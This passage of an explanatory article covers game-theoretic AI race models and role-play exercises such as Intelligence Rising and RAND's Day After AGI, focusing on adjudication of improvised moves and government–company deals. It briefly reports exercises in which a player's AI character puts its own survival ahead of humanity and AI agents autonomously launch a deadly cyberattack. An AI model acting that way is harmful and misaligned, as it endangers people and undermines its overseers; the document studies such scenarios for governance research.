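# Unanticipated strategies players invent in AI competition exercises

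## What race models allow, and what counts as an unanticipated move

AI competition exercises are role-play or tabletop games in which people act as governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves, in a scenario about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience running 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, over four years. Other researchers study the race with mathematical models, in which a few developers choose from a fixed list of options.

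*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), lets each of two countries choose only between Baseline and Accelerated, which is faster and puts less effort into reducing risk. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) gives players no list of options, and participants tried taxing technology companies or breaking them up. It is hard to say in advance whether a president who breaks up the country's leading AI company would slow the race or speed it up, and neither Baseline nor Accelerated describes that move.

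In game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a player is anyone who makes decisions in the game, whether a country, a firm or a research team. A move is one action, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. A strategy is a plan with a move for every situation that could come up.

Moves and strategies are easy to confuse because they are the same thing in a game played only once, with everyone choosing at the same moment. They differ when two countries choose twice. Each country's strategy must then include a first move, a reply if the rival chose Baseline, and a reply if the rival chose Accelerated, so two possible moves produce eight possible strategies.

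A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own, though the outcome may not be good for anyone.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of a bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950 and Albert Tucker later named. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal is what game theorists call a dominant strategy, because each suspect does better by choosing it no matter what the other does. Yet both would prefer that they both stay silent than that they both betray.

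The RAND report, announced in December 2025, applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to accelerate, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives A and the other country receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which stands for the harm from catastrophes such as losing control of the AI, its misuse to make new weapons, or a war between great powers.

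Some invented numbers show how it works. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25.

| First country, second country | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Baseline | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Baseline, Accelerated | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Accelerated, Baseline | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Accelerated, Accelerated | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When the catastrophe costs 1, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival is careful (7 against 6) or racing (5 against 3). Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, though they would get 6 each if both were careful. When the catastrophe costs 3, a country does worse by accelerating if its rival is careful (5 against 6), but still does better by accelerating if its rival is racing (3 against 1). This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both race, and the countries have to find their way to the careful one. In general,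 Abraham and colleagues show that the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side is what a country expects to gain, before the cost of catastrophe, by being the only one to accelerate, which is 2 in this example.

People disagree about which of these games the real race resembles. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it can trust the other to do the same. They reason that the beliefs that might motivate a race (that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first) also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the familiar argument that "we" must build AGI because "they" will. The disagreement is important,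 but it is about the sizes of the payoffs, since a trust dilemma can have the same two players and the same two moves as a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect some ordinary return on their AI investments in the meantime. Suppose first that each country sticks to one option until AGI arrives. Shared caution is then stable if

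(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where C is each country's return per round when both are careful, and F is the return of a country that accelerates alone. With the numbers above and c = 1, the square bracket equals 1. If p is 0.9, caution has to earn about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If AGI is as likely as not to arrive in any given round, it has to earn a full point more.

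Countries can also react to each other. In a strategy called a grim trigger, a country stays at Baseline until its rival accelerates, and then accelerates forever. This can keep both countries careful if AGI is unlikely to come in any one round and ordinary returns are better when both are careful than when both race. The repeated game therefore has far more strategies than the single-shot game, but the same number of moves.

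### Racing to the precipice

An older model lets teams choose a degree of safety instead of one of two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Once a team has won, the other teams' safety levels do not affect these probabilities.

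A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ determines how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. If μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the real situation when they wrote. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the team also runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would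 have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which falls to zero once μ reaches en.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at that capability divided by (en − e + 1), up to 1. When μ is below that divisor, the chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. When μ is below e, the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). Rederiving these formulas from the assumptions gives the same results.

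Take two teams with capabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and let μ and e both be 1.

- **Nobody knows anything:** both teams choose safety 0.5. The scores are 0.4 and 0.1, the stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%.
- **Each knows its own capability:** the teams choose 0.45 and 0.30. The stronger team wins again, with a 55% chance of disaster.
- **Everyone knows everything:** the stronger team has a lead of 0.3, so it chooses safety 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. It can afford no more caution than that. At 0.3, the weaker team could draw level only by dropping its own safety to zero, which would make disaster certain if it won.

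That is one draw of capabilities. Averaged over all possible draws, still with μ = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster (some entries need the longer formulas that the paper supplies for larger μ):

| Teams and enmity | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
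| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which is the paper's best-known result. Enmity also matters a great deal, since halving it cuts the chance of disaster for two ignorant teams from 50% to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects. No team in their model can do any of these things, because the modeler fixes enmity and the number of teams before the race begins, and a team chooses only its safety level. The researchers knew that other moves existed, but treated them as advice to people outside the game.

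### What the models fix in advance

A race model specifies who the players are. Abraham and colleagues model two countries and assume that each guides its firms' actions. A government in this model cannot nationalize an AI company, because companies do not act independently. Armstrong and colleagues model any number of teams, but no government above them. Neither model treats the AI as a player, though exercises sometimes do. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI system in a simulation based on AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, and growing more capable with each half-hour round.

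The models also fix the list of moves, as the examples above show, and what the players know. In the RAND model, both countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks. The 2013 model varies what teams know, but a team cannot change its own situation by spying on a rival or publishing its results. This omission is curious because espionage is common enough in the exercises that Avin and colleagues list it among the actions their participants tried. Successful spying would move a team partway from the middle column of the table above to the right-hand column.

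No player in either model can sign an enforceable agreement. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, an attempt to agree on Baseline is likely to fail for this reason. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments, but the game has no move for proposing, negotiating or paying for such a scheme.

Abraham and colleagues use so few quantities that they can say precisely when cooperation becomes stable, which nobody can do for a role-play in which anything may happen. They acknowledge the model's limits by naming eleven assumptions that later work could change. Most concern payoffs, probabilities, timing or information. Only one change would add players (more states, and private firms), and another would split the pursuit of AGI into separate strategies for developing it and for spreading its use. Compared with the 2013 model, the 2025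 report adds repeated play but allows only two players instead of any number, and two options instead of a range.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds sabotage, destabilizing new weapons and preemptive strikes. The main players are still the United States and China. In the simplest version, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

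### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

When someone reports that players in an exercise made an unanticipated move, they could mean that the move isn't in the formal model, that it isn't in the exercise's rules, or that it surprised experts. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

A move's absence from a race model is easy to check but doesn't prove much about how inventive the player was. If the model has only two options, nearly everything a head of state does would count as unanticipated. The result also depends on the model. RAND's 2025 game left out sabotage and the game Root published in June 2026 included it, so the same act of sabotage would count as unanticipated under the first but not the second.

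Whether a move can fall outside the rules depends on the exercise's design. In the early, unstructured games that Avin and colleagues ran, time and the players' creativity were the only limits, so no move could. Their later, semi-structured game has a fixed diagram of technologies to research, a limited supply of AI talent to assign, and dice rolls that determine whether research succeeds. Players in that game can make a move the rules don't cover, and the facilitator then has to judge what happens.

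The claim that a move surprised experts is the most interesting of these claims and by far the hardest to establish. Avin and colleagues end each unstructured game by asking participants which actions or developments they found surprising. The answers are useful, but the participants had varying expertise and answered after the event. The same paper cites earlier work by DeWeerd, which found that people will accept from history what they would have rejected as a prediction. A firmer test would have experts write down the moves they expect before play starts, then compare their lists with the moves players make.

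Avin and colleagues tell players to be realistic but not too conservative, and suggest as a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be something the player thinks is only 10% likely. Players make some of the odd moves in such a game because the facilitator asked for them, so the frequency of these moves is not a forecast.

Still, there is some reason to expect real surprises. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which experts and novices alike predicted decisions in conflicts poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other party's place. People who took the roles and dealt with one another were much more accurate. The experiments covered conflicts in general and measured accuracy, so they only indirectly support the idea that role-play turns up moves an expert would miss.

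Nationalization can count as unanticipated in one sense but not in another. Neither of the models above includes it. In an unstructured exercise, however, it breaks no rule, and a player in the role of president can simply announce it. It should also hardly surprise an expert, since governments have taken over important industries many times, as the United States did with its railroads in 1917. But an expert might well fail to predict when a player would do it, or on what terms.

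## How an exercise turns an improvised move into an outcome

When a player announces that the government is taking over an AI company, someone has to decide whether the takeover works, what its downsides are and who runs the company afterwards. Game designers call this adjudication, and it can rest on judgment, rules, dice or a mix of these. A race model doesn't need adjudication because its formulas determine the payoffs once both countries have chosen. An improvised move has no predefined payoff, so someone, usually the facilitator, has to decide the result during the game.

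Role-play is a poor method for many questions. Edward Parson's 1996 essay *What Can You Learn from a Game?* gives three conditions under which it is suitable, which Avin and colleagues adopt: important outcomes depend on the decisions of several parties who affect one another, the choices open to those parties are ambiguous or poorly known, and large, complex organizations may have to work together. The second condition matters most here, since a modeler can't write down payoffs for moves that nobody has thought of.

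Avin and colleagues add two conditions from J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher (not the Armstrong of the race model): large changes are coming, and the decision makers are in conflict. If only small changes were coming, a forecaster could extrapolate from the past. A race to advanced AI plausibly meets all five conditions, so role-play is worth trying, though any particular facilitator may still be a poor judge.

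### How Intelligence Rising took shape

In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried out a role-play about AI strategy. It stayed free-form for the next two years, and the facilitator decided the results of players' actions, sometimes with a random number generator. In one of these games, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, an AGI that sources gave anywhere from a 25% to a 75% chance of being safe, and a Chinese plan to settle 10,000 people on Mars.

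Games this loose are hard to compare. In September 2019 a larger group met in Oxford for a five-day workshop and built the first structured version, Intelligence Rising. Two of its four teams play states, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies, typically Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese firm Tencent. The designers had tried other teams in the free-form games and found that actors with neither an AI lab nor authority over one had few moves and seldom changed the result.

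Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team takes two policy actions, which the players describe in their own words and which can be almost anything. It also divides up its AI research effort, under detailed rules. A diagram called the technology tree shows which technologies a team must develop before it can start on others, and which products each one makes possible. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI "talent" it had assigned to a project. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power.

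When the pandemic pushed the game online in 2020, the designers simplified the tree to two lanes. One lane covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Progress runs through four levels. The highest is radically transformative AI, Gruetzemacher and colleagues' term for AI expected to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the game, this can be a single goal-driven AGI or a broad collection of AI services. The designers also added winning conditions for each team, conditions under which everybody loses, and "concerns", which are harms that AI products cause unless a team acts to reduce them.

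The rules cover research in detail but include very little about politics. Even in research, players found gaps. Avin and colleagues noticed that some players were happy to innovate "around" the research system by proposing products that weren't on the cards or founding new organizations.

### One move through one turn

In a hypothetical case that follows the game's steps, the US team (a president and a secretary of defense) decides to take over Alphabet's AI lab.

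The idea starts as a discussion within the team. The president has only two policy actions for two years of government, so a takeover leaves one for everything else, whether that is a treaty with China, a response to unemployment or preparation for the election that the US team faces every second turn. The designers chose this limit to make attention scarce.

Next the teams negotiate, though promises made at this stage aren't binding. The president can offer Alphabet a contract instead of a takeover, ask China how it would react, or keep quiet. Talking to Alphabet may win its consent, but it also gives the company time to prepare.

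Then every team commits to its actions without seeing what the others have chosen, and a team may keep an action or a research project secret. Alphabet might move its most advanced work into a hidden project on the same turn that the US team decides to seize the lab. The US team would then seize a lab whose best research is no longer where the government expects to find it.

The facilitator now resolves all the actions together. Some are easy because the team has the authority to do what it says. Others need a comparison of power scores, a dice roll, or both. In this case, the facilitator has to settle two moves that affect each other and decide how much of the hidden project the government finds, all while several teams wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that judging actions in real time can be hard when players may do almost anything.

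At the start of the next turn, the facilitator describes the new state of the world to everyone and tells each team privately what only it should know. If the takeover succeeded, the teams may change. Facilitators have merged teams and created new organizations as a result of such moves. They also adjust the scores. In one example from the study, China nationalizes the technology company Baidu, which raises China's cyber power enough to give it a decisive advantage. The other teams must then plan around the new score.

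The takeover can also affect how the game ends, but the result again depends on chance. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, the facilitator usually calls for a dice roll to decide whether the system is safe, so a government that seized a lab to make it more careful can still end up with an unsafe system.

### What the facilitators wrote down

Recording a move is the last step, and it is less orderly than the earlier ones. A study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, published in the journal *Futures* in February 2025, covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Three people facilitated the games, some of them jointly. Avin ran 20, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. All three had helped design the game, and they also co-wrote the study.

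After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage or agreements between states, by how strongly they had featured. Facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

To produce the findings, Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a digest of their own forms. Each facilitator then separately listed recurring storylines, strategies and behaviors, and the three sorted the lists into clusters together. Statements in the study that something happened in "most games" are therefore based on the facilitators' shared judgment, aided by notes, and seldom on a count.

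A typical game had 8 to 12 players, mostly from existing groups such as university courses, think tanks and AI companies, so they were far from a random sample. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in risks from AI. Such players probably know more possible moves than most people, but they may also share a sense of which ones are sensible.

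### How a check can decide a move

The takeover of Alphabet would face obstacles that no player created, because facilitators required US attempts at nationalization to pass extra checks. These included a test of internal stability, representing opposition in Congress, and an opposed test of soft power, representing the company fighting the government in court. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list no such checks for China, where they treat complete nationalization as acceptable.

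An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each side in the opposed test rolls one six-sided die and adds its soft power, and the government needs the higher total. Suppose also that the stability test requires a roll of 4 or more.

| Soft power | No check | Opposed test only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government 5, company 3 | 100% | 72% | 36% |
| Government 5, company 6 | 100% | 28% | 14% |

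The same move by the same president could be certain to succeed or unlikely to, depending on which tests the facilitator thinks fair. Its chances also depend on timing, because companies tend to gain soft power as the game goes on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this is how companies escape the most drastic government action. A president who waits until a takeover looks urgent may therefore attempt it when it is least likely to work.

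The checks are reasonable. Congress and the courts would surely respond to the seizure of Alphabet, and a game in which a president could do it by announcement would teach players something false. But the checks also partly account for the study's finding that complete nationalization is less common in the United States than in China. The rulings made it harder in the United States, and players who know about the checks may not try it at all.

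The study's three facilitators also did not always resolve the same issue in the same way, for example nationalization or the safety of an advanced AI system. They have doctorates in the philosophy of science, computer science and information systems, but the moves they judge involve law, war and diplomacy. They compared notes between games, which made their rulings more consistent but their impressions less independent.

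Sometimes the facilitator can leave a judgment to the players. Intelligence Rising has an optional rule for treaties called the defection check. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it is complying or trying to cheat, and tells it how easy cheating would be, given the effort that went into verification. The facilitator still judges how good the verification is, but the people playing a government decide whether it breaks its word, which seems better than leaving it to dice.

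Wargame designers have other ways to limit one person's influence. Some appoint a "white cell" of one or more people who only adjudicate. Others run matrix games, which score an action in a structured way, for instance by the resources a team commits to it. Avin and colleagues use a debrief in which the facilitator reveals everything that was hidden and players record any disagreement with how actions were resolved. This may improve the next game, but it comes too late for a good move that the facilitator has already ruled out.

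Designers are now trying software as the game master. In a role-play that Contrary Research prepared for a retreat, five teams each submit one to three secret actions per round, and an AI game master processes them together and narrates the result. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, wants to build an online game for millions of people in which language models play the other characters, according to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. A language model can handle five teams acting at once, but it still has to predict what Congress would do, and a consistent bias in its predictions would affect every game it ran.

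### Two other formats

The AI Futures Project runs an exercise with a human facilitator. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for one session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes the format. The story starts in January 2028, when a leading US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else, decides how contested actions turn out, and rolls dice for the ones that could go either way.

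With more roles, more people can start an action or object to one. The word "contested" suggests that a move simply happens if nobody opposes it, so a player who quietly gets everyone's consent can avoid a dice roll.

Adler played the AI in an exercise with about a dozen people. He first rolled dice to find out what the AI valued, and got one that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The designers left the AI's goals to chance, but Adler had to come up with its plans himself. He notes that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. The strategies an AI player invents are therefore a lower bound on what such a system might think of.

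Each turn of the AI Futures exercise lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A session takes three or four hours, which allows six to eight turns, or between six months and two years of simulated time. A law that takes 18 months to pass fits inside a single turn of Intelligence Rising, but would take up most of an AI Futures game, and the AI might become too advanced for the law before it passed. AI Futures players therefore have good reason to prefer moves that take effect immediately, such as an order, a leak or an attack.

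RAND's Day After AGI exercises leave much less room for improvisation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions with 10 to 16 participants. In the four runs it reports, every participant played a senior US official meeting with others to advise the president, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Nobody played China or an AI company. The officials discuss courses of action that their staffs present, much as they would in a real meeting, and recommend a way forward.

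In the first of the scenario's two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. RAND wrote that development in advance, so a group that recommended confronting China learns the same thing as a group that recommended cooperating with it.

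| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise | RAND's Day After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Usually 8–12, in four teams | About a dozen, in separate roles | 10–16, all on the US side in these runs |
| Time covered by a turn | Two years | One to three months | One stage of a crisis |
| Source of moves | The players | The players | Staff options, which players debate |
| What settles the result | Facilitator, power scores, dice | Facilitator, with dice if uncertain | A script written beforehand |

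An improvised move in the RAND format never gets an outcome. A notetaker writes it down, and RAND's analysts later sort the notes into issues the players had to judge, capabilities they wished they had and plans they wanted ready. In the Robot Insurgency runs, for example, the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised, but nobody tested whether those steps would have worked. The exercise can still collect ideas, and it avoids the risk that a facilitator's ruling will make a weak idea look strong.

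A script also lets RAND put the same problem to many groups. Rich Girven, writing for RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 people each time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers the scenario closest to a race. In it, China announces a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months, and a US company says it already has AGI and asks Washington for support. RAND's designers made these bold moves for the government and the firm, and the players could only respond to them.

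### What seems to encourage invention

The 2020 rule of thumb that one action in ten should be a one-in-ten long shot makes some sense. If a real government has a 90% chance of doing the obvious thing at each of ten decisions, the chance that it does so all ten times is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Players who always chose the most likely move would therefore be acting out a history that probably won't happen. An occasional long shot corrects for this, but the rule doesn't help players choose among the unlikely moves, which far outnumber the obvious ones.

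According to the Montréal announcement for the AI Futures exercise, each participant should act as their actor realistically would, because the aim is to build the most plausible branch of the future. A player who takes this seriously may drop a strange idea without voicing it, even if the real actor might have tried it.

Scarcity is also meant to encourage invention. Avin and colleagues say that competition for the limited supply of AI talent drives players to seek more creative solutions. A team that can't outspend its rival on research has to think about poaching staff, stealing results or changing the rules. However, Avin and colleagues did not compare games with and without the limit, and scarcity could also discourage invention, because a team with two policy actions may not want to risk one on an experiment.

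As more AI capabilities became available in the 2019 version, some players felt overwhelmed by the choices. They picked research projects at random or settled for the first one that seemed good enough.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players were more creative in person, where arguments among teammates often produced bolder actions than video calls did. This is plausible, but the games moved online in 2020 and resumed in person only in 2022, and participants' knowledge of AI risk grew over the whole period. Some of the extra creativity could have come from that knowledge.

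Players also invent moves that help them win. States in Intelligence Rising often try to build up soft, hard or cyber power because these count toward victory. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, which plans a game for about 50 people, considers having no victory conditions and letting the simulation run. That felt more scientific to the designer, who still wanted some way to win so that the game would be satisfying to play. Explicit goals give players a reason to search hard for clever moves, but also to ignore those that don't count toward victory.

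Improvisation doesn't work equally well for every role. People playing governments in Intelligence Rising often struggled to come up with inventive regulation, even with complete freedom. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see this as a reason for governments to bring in outside experts early.

### When an invention becomes a rule

If players keep making a move that the rules don't cover, the facilitator has to keep improvising its outcome, and eventually it is easier to write a rule. In Intelligence Rising this happened with compute, the chips and data centers that AI development needs. The 2019 game represented the inputs to research mainly as talent, and a later version combined researchers, data and compute into a single score for research capacity. If a team cut off a rival's chips, the facilitator had to estimate how far the rival's score would fall. Compute became so contentious that a participant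 asked for a way to model it, and the designers added a separate mechanism.

A rule like this makes rulings more consistent. The outcome of a blockade of chip exports, for example, no longer depends on how much the facilitator happens to know about semiconductors. The rule also makes the strategy easier to find. The first team to attack a rival's chip supply had to think of the move itself, but later teams can work out from the rules that compute is valuable and that somebody might try to take it.

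In 2023 the designers introduced a "Policy Tree", which draws on published research about governing advanced AI. It presumably shows players policy options they would otherwise have to think up, as the technology tree does for research. That should help the government players who ran out of ideas, but it would also make it harder to tell whether a player invented a policy or found it on the diagram. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used the Policy Tree out of their set of 43.

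Smith and colleagues also made small adjustments to the scenario and courses of action between runs of the RAND exercise, to sharpen the discussion in light of earlier runs. An option that staff present to the fourth group may therefore come partly from what the first group said.

Designers can also restrict moves they find distracting. In September 2025 Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals and other sentient beings, ran an adapted version of the AI Futures exercise in Warsaw, with four rounds over three hours, for 19 leaders of the animal movement. In *AGI animals wargame*, the organizers say that next time they would force more of the players' actions to be about animals and fewer about the AI race. If they do, the next group will make fewer race moves, whatever its players think about the race.

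## Deals between governments and AI firms, up to nationalization

Many improvised moves in AI exercises are deals between a government and an AI company in the same country, in which each wants something from the other. A race model that treats "the US" as one player can't represent these deals, because whatever the government and the company give each other cancels out within that player.

Suppose the US government wants a company to build an autonomous weapon, which picks and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The weapon is worth 10 to the government, and the company would lose staff and reputation worth 4 by building it. Any payment between 4 and 10 leaves both better off, and they will argue over the amount. If a modeler merges them into one player, that player pays itself. It gains 10 − 4 = 6 whatever the payment, so "the US" builds the weapon.

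Two separate players might not manage it. Suppose the government has no cash to spare and promises the company a tax break worth 6 after the next election. If the company sees only a 50% chance that the next president will keep the promise, the tax break is worth 3 to it today. It would lose 4 by building the weapon, so it refuses. It might also agree and then do the work badly, or hide its best research so that the government never asks for it. A player who controls both the government and the company can't refuse its own request or hide research from itself.

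### Chinese teams merged and American teams bargained

A model that treats a government and its companies as one player seems to be more accurate for some countries than for others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in Intelligence Rising, the players representing the Chinese government and the Chinese technology company spent most of their turns at the same table, planning together. The facilitators had introduced them as separate teams, and nobody had told them to merge. A model with a single Chinese player would describe those games fairly well.

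The US government team spent its early turns trying to persuade US companies to join forces or agree on a strategy, and the companies often wanted a favor first. US companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

This contrast may reflect the players' ideas about China more than China itself. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, 7 in the US, 7 in Belgium, Sweden, France or Singapore, and 8 entirely online. The players came mainly from the US and Europe, and many were more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones. Real Chinese companies do clash with their government. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them.

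### Lenient rules and weapons work

In the lightest deal, the government offers a company favorable regulation rather than money, and in return the company coordinates its research with the government's plans. In the game, a US company can hold out for such terms because it grows so large that its research capacity and spare cash match or exceed what the government can put into AI.

The government then finds it hard to check whether a company is keeping its side of the deal, because the company can accept the lenient rules and continue a project in secret. Rigorous audits of the labs would help, but players rarely made them a priority.

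The company also risks losing the favor under a new president. Ross Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. He added that AI safety can sometimes stay a priority if people treat it as part of national security. A company that wants its deal to outlast an election might therefore do well to present it as a national security matter from the start.

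In quite a few games, US companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. The government team approached the companies because they had more research capacity. The request caused arguments within the company team, which sometimes refused. According to the preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the two sides reached agreements on either resources or policy.

Companies often contested this kind of work, but in many games they did it in secret as their side of a bargain with the government. Secrecy lets the company avoid a fight with staff and customers who would object, and lets the government avoid alerting China. The deal can fail if the secret comes out. Even if it stays secret, the work can do harm, since the facilitators regard autonomous weapons as destabilizing in themselves.

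The typical four-team game gives the US government unrealistically little bargaining power in these talks because it includes only one American company. If that company refuses, the government has no alternative. The real Pentagon has several suppliers. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By February 2026 Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying its technology to a new internal military network, according to an AP report published by PBS. In the example above, a competitor that would lose only 2 by building the weapon could underbid the company that would lose 4, so the reluctant company's refusal would change very little.

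### State funding, and a company that asks for it

In most games, governments competed in the AI race by funding their companies, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. Such deals give the government faster progress without having to run a laboratory, and give the company money and a powerful customer.

When neither the US nor the Chinese government did much, US companies tended to reach radically transformative AI before Chinese ones, but they often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded with force. When only the Chinese government was heavily involved, the race could be closer, though US companies still had more talent. State support can apparently help a company catch up, at least under the facilitators' rules.

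Governments find it harder to make the AI race safer by funding safety research, because companies can easily move their own money elsewhere. Suppose a company has 10 units of research effort and plans to spend 2 on safety. If the government gives it 2 more for safety, the company can put all 10 of its own units into speed. Safety effort then stays at 2, while effort spent on speed rises from 8 to 10. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw companies try something similar. As they neared radically transformative AI, companies either ignored safety until the very end or tried to persuade governments to invest in it to share the cost.

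In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, a company that claims to have reached AGI asks the government for support while China's $200 billion program is under way. Predd and colleagues report that participants in the six runs debated what was holding AI companies back, then often favored capital investment and looser energy regulation. Participants also identified ways to give labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Data access is a clever offer because no private investor can match it. But a government can't easily take data back once a company has trained a model on it, and it would have to decide who may use a model trained on classified files.

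Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge whether such claims were true. A company asking for money has a reason to exaggerate how close it is to AGI, and competitors would soon learn to make the same claim. Girven lists credible technical verification and ways of acting on very short timescales among the needs that came up across the six runs. These two needs conflict because careful verification takes time.

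The size of the response depended on what participants believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Participants also wanted a framework for dealings between the government and AI companies, so that officials could settle some terms before a company makes an urgent request. But the company's request in the exercise was scripted, so the exercise can't show what a company would agree to in return, or whether it would take the support and keep its best work hidden.

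### Partnerships and the decision to deploy

In a public–private partnership, a government and a firm develop AI together while the firm keeps some ownership or control. The government brings money and protection, and the firm brings its researchers and technology. In Intelligence Rising games, joint organizations tended to appear in the middle of the game, some of them only for safety research. Late in the game, large US companies tended to join a partnership to develop the most advanced AI.

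American partnerships often let the company decide whether to deploy radically transformative AI, while the government kept the military force to defend it. The government might therefore have to fight a war over a system it can't stop the company from switching on. It could demand a veto when it sets up the partnership, but a company that is already close to finishing the system has less reason to grant one.

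Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that direct races between states occurred in a large minority of games and often required "nationalisation", but they define the word there to include partnerships between governments and companies. We therefore can't tell from this how often a government took a company over completely. Elsewhere in the study, they separate the two and find that partnerships are the easier option in the United States.

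### Buying shares

A government that buys most of a company's shares can normally choose its directors, and through them its managers. The other shareholders keep part of the profits and may welcome the capital. In one example from Intelligence Rising, the US team takes a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division.

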